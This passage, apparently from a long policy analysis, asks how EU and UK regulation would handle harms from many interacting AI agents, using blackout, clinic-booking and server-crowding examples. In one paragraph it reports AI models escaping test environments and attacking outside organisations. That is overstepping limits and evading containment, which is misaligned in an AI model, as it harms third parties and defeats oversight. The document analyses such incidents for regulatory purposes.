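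Better guidance would not make German fuel prices or the 2010 flash crash, two of the article's main examples, reportable. Pricing and trading software is not on the Act's high-risk list, and losing money is hardly "serious harm to property". The article also calls the guidance legally binding, but guidance can only explain the Act. Lawmakers would have to amend the Act to cover high prices or market crashes.

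The guidance was due in August 2025, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Commission had not published a final version by late July 2026. The criticism had therefore not led to any official change by that time.

### Two agents that black out a town

Suppose a town gets its electricity through two power lines owned by different network companies. Either line alone can carry the whole town's demand for 15 minutes. Each company uses an AI agent from a different provider to keep its line from overheating. When a line gets too hot, its agent checks that the other line is working, then disconnects its own line for ten minutes to let it cool.

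On a hot evening, both lines reach their limit at the same time. At 18:00:00 each agent confirms that the other line is working. One second later both agents disconnect their lines, and the town loses power for nine hours. A patient who depends on a breathing machine at home dies. Each agent had passed its tests and made the required check.

If this happened in December 2026, neither provider would have to report it under Article 73, because the classification rules would not yet apply. From December 2027 the agents would be high-risk, since their purpose is to keep the electricity supply safe. If both agents were new products, their providers would have to consider two questions.

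One question is whether there was an incident at all, since a provider could say that its agent worked as intended. But the definition covers incidents as well as malfunctions, and the law firm Hunton notes that the draft guidance includes "unexpected behaviors". If two safety systems together black out a town, that should qualify, even if neither did anything unusual on its own.

The other question is whether each agent caused the blackout. Each was a "but for" cause, because the town would have kept its power if either agent had left its line connected. Both providers should therefore report. The death matters legally because a blackout that ends after nine hours may not count as "irreversible". When someone has died, each provider has at most ten days to report.

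A provider may not realise that its agent was involved. Its log shows that the agent checked the other line and disconnected correctly, so the obvious explanation is that the other line failed. An authority that received both logs could see that the agents disconnected together. But if one clock were three seconds slow, one agent would appear to have cut off a town that already depended on its line. Unlike the EU's trading rules, Article 73 does not require synchronised clocks.

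If the agents run on models above the computing threshold, the models' developers already have a separate duty to report. Today, the only report under the AI Act might therefore come from a company that has never dealt with either power line. The Code asks developers to make it easy for customers to tell them about incidents, but developers can't report incidents they don't hear about.

Small changes to the example would take the agents' providers outside Article 73. For example, if the agents' job were to save money, they would probably not be high-risk, so the article would not apply. The 2026 amendment excludes systems that only improve efficiency, unless a failure or malfunction would endanger people or property, and neither agent failed.

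Article 73 can work when two systems cause a harm together, but it may produce no reports when 50 do. Suppose 50 agents from 50 providers each add one megawatt of demand to a network with 40 megawatts to spare. The network fails, but it would still have failed if any one agent had been absent, so each provider could truthfully say that its agent made no difference.

### The Commission's powers and its first possible cases

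Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from model developers, test their models and have a model withdrawn from the market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent breach. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Articles 92 and 93 give the Commission a no-fault power. It can evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk without suspecting a breach. A warning from an independent scientific panel can prompt an evaluation. If the evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk.

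The 2026 amendment also made the AI Office responsible for supervising most AI systems that a company builds on its own model. The Office can inspect these companies, demand explanations and order them to preserve data. National authorities still supervise systems that protect power networks, whoever developed the model, and most agents that one company builds on another's model. Two agents that cause harm together may therefore have different supervisors.

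The first formal investigations may concern much simpler cases. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open proceedings in December or January. The Commission has confirmed only that it asked both companies for information and is assessing their replies.

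In these cases everyone knows which companies ran the agents and which organisations the agents attacked. The dispute is about whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and testing before a product's release. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, that lawyers were questioning the Act's reach. The Commission can reply that Article 55 expressly covers risks from a model's development. If it wins that argument, it can ask whether each company assessed the risk properly and hold responsible any that did not. If it asked the same about the two power-line agents, it might find only that both providers had done careful work.

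### Adding up reports on separate models

The AI Office receives reports from all the developers that sign the Code, so it can notice risks that no single developer can. Suppose three developers each test how agents built on their model respond when electricity suddenly becomes cheap. Each finds that its agents would switch on appliances and car chargers that draw a total of three gigawatts. The grid has eight gigawatts to spare, so each developer reports an acceptable risk. The AI Office can add the figures and see that the combined demand of nine gigawatts would exceed the grid's spare capacity.

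This works only if the developers test the same situation, but the Code lets them write their own scenarios. The AI Office could ask all of them to include a few common scenarios, just as bank supervisors give every bank the same stress test.

Even then, the sum leaves out how the agents would affect one another. The first agents to start charging would push the price up. The others might then wait, keeping demand below nine gigawatts, or all of them might stop at once and start again when the price fell, making demand swing up and down. Only a simulation with all three models would show which is more likely. The Commission can obtain access to each model, and nothing in its evaluation powers appears to prevent it from running them together.

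It would still need to get realistic instructions for the agents from the businesses that use them. It would also have to find out about agents built on smaller models, which use the same grid but do not appear in any developer's report.

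## How the instruments compare when personal AI agents crowd a shared service

When many people send AI agents to the same booking page or server, the agents can waste capacity that would have been enough for everyone. Researchers measured this and related failures in late 2026, as Meta was launching a personal agent in the UK.

### Separate agents for each user

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested what happens when people who share a limited resource each have their own agent. They built 77 scenarios in four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers sharing a software release queue, patients sharing a clinic's calendar, and groups sharing a food order or a holiday booking. In each scenario, they compared a team of agents, one per user, with a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone. They tested up to five leading models in each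 setting.

The coordinator usually did better. These are the results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 when the separate agents could send each other messages.

| Setting | Measure of success | Separate agents | Coordinator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% |
| Software release | Value of released work, as a share of the best possible | 81% | 92% |
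| Clinic | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% |

In the clinic setting, the calendar was already full, so the clinic could see an urgent patient only if someone with a routine appointment moved. Opus 5's agents often booked the urgent patient for a later day instead. The researchers solved most of this problem by telling every agent to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from relatives and book before ending the call. Success rose to 95.3%, higher than the coordinator achieved without those instructions. The experiment is evidence that separate agents can use a calendar badly, but nobody in it held a spare slot, so it doesn't measure how often they would double-book.

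A small change to the platform also helped with the shared orders and bookings. One agent often checked out before reading the others' messages. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed attempts with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read all its messages, and 73% of Opus 5's reruns succeeded, compared with 46% without the rule.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, studied crowding more directly. Sixteen agents each had one job to run on either of two servers. The larger server could complete six jobs per round and the smaller one two. In one version, the agents could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. All 16 first chose the larger server. The ten it rejected all switched to the smaller one, and the eight rejected there all switched back. The same thing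 happened in all 12 groups. When the researchers hid the request counts, the agents finished sooner.

In another version, nine agents still had jobs to run in the last round and had just learned that the larger server was working again after a breakdown.

jobs completed = min(requests to larger server, 6) + min(requests to smaller server, 2)

Nine agents complete eight jobs if seven choose the larger server and two choose the smaller one. In each of 24 runs, all the agents built on Claude Haiku 5.5 chose the larger server, so they completed six jobs per run and left the smaller server idle. All five models in the study left some capacity unused.

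Any one of those nine agents had a 6 in 9 chance of succeeding at the larger server but would certainly have succeeded by switching to the smaller one, so a more capable agent would have switched out of self-interest. At the clinic, however, an agent gains nothing by giving up its spare slot. More capable agents may therefore solve the server problem without help, but we have no reason to expect them to solve the clinic's.

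### When no agent takes responsibility for the whole

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied teams whose agents all work for the same organisation. A manager agent and eight coding agents had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. No software could meet both the safety target and the cost target in their instructions. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for a single agent's. With an older model, the gap was only one point. On a different task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview's teams were only three points behind on safety.

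The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed sick patients or try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first.

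An organisation can appoint such an agent, but patients who book separately can't. The booking service is the only participant that could do a similar job for them. The study tested only Claude models, so other companies' agents may behave differently.

### Muse and the letter to ministers

Meta launched its AI agent Muse in the UK on 24 November 2026. Muse had already passed 11 million users in the United States and Canada, according to *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (Ingham, 2026). Eight days before the launch, the CMA, the Financial Conduct Authority, Ofcom and the ICO (the data protection regulator) sent ministers a joint letter about personal agents. They wrote through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which coordinates their work. DRCF (2026) describes the letter as an update on that work and a statement of what the regulators expect from firms.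 *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes the regulators' complaint in the letter that firms' engagement with them "has not been consistently early or open".

In *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), the DRCF's four regulators had already explained how existing law applies to these products. The CMA (2026) lists a supplier's main duties under consumer law, which are to describe its agent honestly, let customers control it easily and offer fair terms. Meta changed its terms after talks with the CMA. But the supplier of an agent that double-books a clinic could meet all of these duties, because the agent serves its own user well. The patient who finds no slot isn't the supplier's customer, at least not in that transaction.

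One expectation that comes closer is that agents must not undermine the operational resilience of the systems they connect to, as reported in KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents*, which relies on two published accounts of the letter. That would cover agents that overload a booking page until it crashes, but probably not a page that works perfectly while half the appointments go unused.

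### A thousand clinics

Suppose that 1,000 clinics each have 100 slots a day for 80 new patients, and that each patient's agent tries to hold two slots until the last hour. Every day 50,000 patients get an appointment, 30,000 don't, and 50,000 slots go unused. If the patients who miss out try again the next day, the queue grows by 30,000 a day. After 20 working days, 600,000 people are waiting, although the clinics had enough slots for everyone. If every agent then switched to one slot, the queue would shrink by only 20,000 a day and take another 30 working days to clear.

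The obvious remedy, a limit of one slot per patient at each clinic, is also weaker at national scale because an agent can hold one slot at each of two nearby clinics. If agents do this, the 100,000 slots again go to 50,000 patients, even though every patient has obeyed every clinic's rule.

The instruments belong to different legal systems, so assume that the clinics are in whichever country the law in question covers.

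### Competition law and the clinics

In a UK market investigation, the clinics' terms and the patients' conduct could count as features of the market, but they don't have an adverse effect on competition. A clinic that sees 50 patients instead of 80 loses 30 fees a day, which gives it a strong reason to change its terms, and clinics that treat patients free of charge don't compete on price at all. A lawyer could still argue that if every private clinic's calendar looks full, no clinic needs a lower price or better service to attract patients. If that argument succeeded, the CMA could bind the clinics, the developers or both, and could limit how long anyone may hold a spare slot.

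Strategic market status could apply to a dominant developer of booking agents, and Meta is easily large enough to meet the turnover test. But designation also requires entrenched market power, and a product that reached the UK in November 2026 has hardly had time to become entrenched.

The European Commission's sector inquiries, Germany's section 32f and Italy's similar power fail for much the same reason, since all three depend on a problem with competition.

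### Financial rules and the clinics

The clinic case meets neither part of the UK's test for a critical third party. Missed medical appointments don't threaten financial stability, and the agents' services haven't failed or been disrupted.

A circuit breaker depends on an exchange price, and appointment slots have none. If a single national service handled all bookings, it could still apply the idea by refusing second bookings whenever patients held more than 1.25 slots each on average, the level at which 80,000 patients fill all 100,000 slots. Unlike a general halt, this would not block a sick patient's first booking. But 1,000 separate booking pages can't calculate that average, and no existing rule on trading halts requires anyone to do so.

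### The EU's platform and AI rules

The Digital Services Act counts harm to public health as a systemic risk, but the clinics' booking service would be too small for the Act's systemic-risk rules to apply. A national service with 80,000 new patients a day would have about 1.7 million users a month, well below the threshold of 45 million. If the Commission decides that ChatGPT's designation covers OpenAI's booking agents, OpenAI will have to assess how those agents affect clinics. It could choose its own remedy, such as a default of one slot per user.

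Double booking may not meet the AI Act's requirement that a risk be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of advanced models, since a short script can do it too. If the Commission successfully argued that it did, it could require the developers to reduce the risk without alleging a breach.

The Act's incident-reporting duties add little. A consumer's booking agent isn't on the list of high-risk systems, so Article 73 doesn't apply to its provider. If a patient died after failing to get an appointment, the developer of an underlying model might have to report to the AI Office. But when thousands of agents have filled the slots, a developer would struggle to tell whether its model was involved.

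### The instruments side by side

| Instrument | Trigger, and whether the clinics meet it | Whom it binds | Evidence | Speed | What it can order | Review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK market investigation | Harm to competition: no | Anyone in the market | An adverse effect is more likely than not | Up to 46 months with a study | Almost any change, even a sale | Tribunal, on legality |
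| UK strategic market status | Entrenched market power: not yet | One large firm | Market power, not harm | 9 months to designate | Rules of conduct | Tribunal, on legality |
| EU sector inquiry | Signs of restricted competition: no | Firms that receive questions | Grounds for an inquiry | About two years | Answers to questions | EU courts |
| German section 32f | Malfunction of competition: no | Firms in the market | Three years of malfunction | Target of 36 months | Data access, contract rules, rarely a sale | Court, on facts and law |
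| UK critical third parties | Threat to financial stability: no | One supplier | Financial firms' dependence | About 6 months to designate | Tests, reports, directions | Judicial review |
| Circuit breaker | Price move on an exchange: no | Everyone on the exchange | A price | Seconds | A pause | Advance approval of the rule |
| Digital Services Act | 45 million EU users: clinics no, ChatGPT yes | One platform | Risk, not harm | Yearly assessment; 19 months to the Temu fine | Better assessments and measures | EU courts |
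| AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Risk from advanced capabilities: doubtful | One model developer | Risk, not harm | Assessment before release | Less risk, or withdrawal of the model | EU courts |

A circuit breaker is fast because regulators settled the difficult questions in advance, one exchange sees all the orders, and a short pause does little harm. A market investigation takes years because it can impose lasting costs on firms that have done nothing wrong, and those firms deserve a hearing. Cutting the time limit therefore means collecting less evidence or giving firms less chance to reply. It would be better to separate setting the rule from applying it. An authority could spend two years deciding when a patient may hold a spare slot, and booking services could then apply the rule to each request within a second. The American price bands for individual shares came about in much this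 way after the crash of 2010.

Designation and the two EU Acts are limited in a different way, because they put duties on each firm separately. If ten developers each supply a tenth of the agents, none of them has to add up all the bookings. The Commission could add up the developers' reports, but it would still need the clinics' figures to know how many slots there were.

None of the instruments compensates patients who went without an appointment. The Digital Services Act comes closest because it lets users claim for losses caused by a platform's breaches of the Act, but a patient who finds a clinic full may never have used the platform. If each missed appointment costs £100, the loss across 30,000 patients is £3 million a day. Assessing and paying so many claims would be expensive, so prevention is probably a better use of public money, except for patients who become seriously ill.

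### Deposits and other rules that clinics can set

A clinic can change its own terms without any new law, and it has good reason to, because it could then see 80 patients instead of 50. Other services have begun to set rules for agents. KBY Technologies, citing The Register, reports that Amazon has blocked shopping agents from its main site, that Walmart lets them in through its own gateway, and that United Airlines has banned transactions by unauthorised bots.

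A deposit would work even when agents spread their bookings over several clinics, because no clinic needs to know what a patient has booked elsewhere. Suppose every clinic takes £30 for each slot and keeps the money if the patient cancels later than the evening before. Suppose also that the value patients place on a spare slot is spread evenly between nothing and £40. Only the quarter who value it at more than £30 will keep a spare slot overnight. That is 20 of a clinic's 80 patients, which matches its 20 spare slots.

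The main objection to deposits is that they are unfair. A rich patient will hardly notice £30, while a poor patient with unpredictable working hours may need the spare slot more and be unable to risk the money. Public clinics that treat patients free of charge may not be allowed to take deposits. A clinic could refund patients who had a good reason to cancel, but staff would have to check the reasons. A strict limit of one slot per patient treats everyone alike, but it gives nobody a spare slot even when 20 are left over.

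A clinic could avoid this waste by collecting requests for ten minutes before confirming any, then giving each patient one slot before offering the spare ones. The futures exchange similarly collected orders during its five-second pause in 2010. The ten-minute delay is trivial, and a fast agent would no longer have an advantage over a patient who telephones. As with the one-slot limit, however, a patient could still request slots at two clinics.

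Some services have less reason to act. A restaurant reservation website that earns a fee for every booking may profit from duplicate bookings, at least until the restaurants complain.

### Identifiers for agents and their users

A limit that covers several clinics works only if they can tell when two bookings are for the same person. Reid and colleagues classify identity as a foundational control, meaning infrastructure that other safeguards depend on, and want an identifiable party to be answerable for every agent. For the clinics, an agent's identifier would also have to be linked to the patient, because one patient could run two agents.

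Identifiers might reduce crowding by themselves. Ezaki and colleagues gave agents numbers without telling them what the numbers were for. In some groups every agent had the same number, and in others each had a different one. With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol or Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the groups with different numbers spread their requests over both servers and completed more jobs. Assigning numbers takes little effort and is worth testing on real services, but it could only help agents choose between clinics and wouldn't give them a reason to hold fewer slots.

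The biggest drawback is the loss of privacy. If each person had one permanent number for every service, anyone with access to the records could see that the same person had visited a psychiatrist and a divorce lawyer. A trusted body could instead issue each person a different code for each kind of service. Clinics could then spot duplicate bookings, but nobody outside that body could link a patient's records across different kinds of service. The body would hold sensitive data, so it would need strict supervision.

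People could also avoid identification by having an agent use an ordinary web browser. Blocking such agents is difficult and may also block disabled users who rely on similar software. Services would probably have more success offering a more reliable way to book to agents that identify themselves.

### Shared records of bookings

If the clinics shared a record of who held which slot, they could enforce a common limit, and a regulator could immediately see that patients held two slots each. The record would be meant to help someone change the rules, not to find a culpable party. The clinics would have to pay for secure storage, and small clinics would need help connecting their systems.

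Letting the agents read such a record is risky, because in the server experiment the agents that could see recent requests all moved together. But hiding everything can be worse. When a server recovered before its official status report was updated, Haiku's agents in one version missed 20% of their deadlines with the request counts and 74% without them, because the counts showed that the server was working. A sensible compromise would give the clinics and regulators the full record immediately and show the agents only which slots are free.

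Better information may not be enough either, because someone still has to be responsible for acting on the record. Paliskara and colleagues examined the urgent patients whose details arrived over several calls and whom Opus 5's agents failed to book in time. In 80% of these cases, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end.

### Common rules for clinics and developers

Reid and colleagues sort systems of agents into three tiers according to the minimum rules that bind any two agents in them. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent, as in the sepsis experiment. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, such as those of a marketplace. Open environments have no central authority, and any shared standards are voluntary. The study is meant as a map for policymakers. It makes no recommendations and does not directly analyse cases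 in which consumers' agents deal only with each other.

On the map, a single clinic is close to the federated tier, because every agent that books there has to accept the clinic's terms. A thousand clinics with separate terms are closer to an open environment, where the study predicts failures across whole populations of agents. The clinics could move towards the federated tier by adopting common terms and admitting only agents whose developers accept them. Those terms could include the shared limit, the identifier and a duty to return unwanted slots early.

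Someone would have to write the terms, test the agents and settle disputes, which would make them a gatekeeper. Large developers could also afford the tests more easily than small ones. Published criteria and a cheap standard test would reduce these problems, and competition law would still apply if the gatekeeper shut out a rival unfairly. Patients without an approved agent would need another way to book, such as by telephone.

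### Joint action by regulators

Regulators could start collecting evidence now. The ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) announces that Meta has agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, and the four regulators in the DRCF have published an online form on which people can describe their experience of personal agents. At little cost, the regulators could also ask every developer how many bookings its agents make, how many they cancel, and how long before the appointment they cancel them. The regulators already know that agents can affect one another in harmful ways. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) describes a DRCF paper from March that covers agents colluding and fixing prices in simulations.

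But cooperation gives the regulators no new powers. Each can enforce only its own laws, none of the four is responsible for running clinics, and Meta could leave a voluntary scheme. Loosemore observes that the regulators are understandably concerned with consumers and that, to his knowledge, nobody senior in government has published a position on agents that use public services. He fears that large technology companies will otherwise set the norms themselves. For public clinics, the regulators' figures would be most useful if sent to health ministers, who are better placed to change how those clinics take bookings.

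### A market-review power not limited to competition

The broadest proposal would let an authority review any service in which interactions cause serious harm and order changes whether or not competition suffers. The consumer test that the UK government proposed in January 2026 would provide part of this power. A general power would also cover harm to people who aren't customers, such as passengers in an ambulance blocked by two driving systems. The authority would need staff who understand health care, transport and energy as well as economics, and each review could still take up to two years.

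Businesses would object that such a power has no natural limit. Almost any disappointing result could justify an order, and a firm could not predict which of its lawful practices an order might target next. Parliament could answer this by limiting orders to the harm caused by the interaction. For example, if a clinic had 60 slots for 80 patients, it would see 30 patients if each agent held two slots and 60 if each held one. The authority could act for the 30 patients who lose out because of double booking, but not for the other 20. They need the clinic to hire more doctors, which is a matter of public spending or the clinic's own business.

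The distinction will be harder to draw when nobody knows how the agents would behave under different rules. The authority would have to test them together, as an inquiry group might test pricing agents. Firms should be able to challenge its conclusions on the merits, and the authority should also have to show that no existing regulator could solve the problem.

Opponents could reasonably add that Parliament can legislate for each sector when a problem appears. This approach gives firms more certainty and leaves the choice with elected politicians. But it is slow, as the long wait for the first critical suppliers showed. The case for a general power is strongest where no single service can fix the problem by changing its own terms, for example when agents from many developers charge cars from the same electricity grid.
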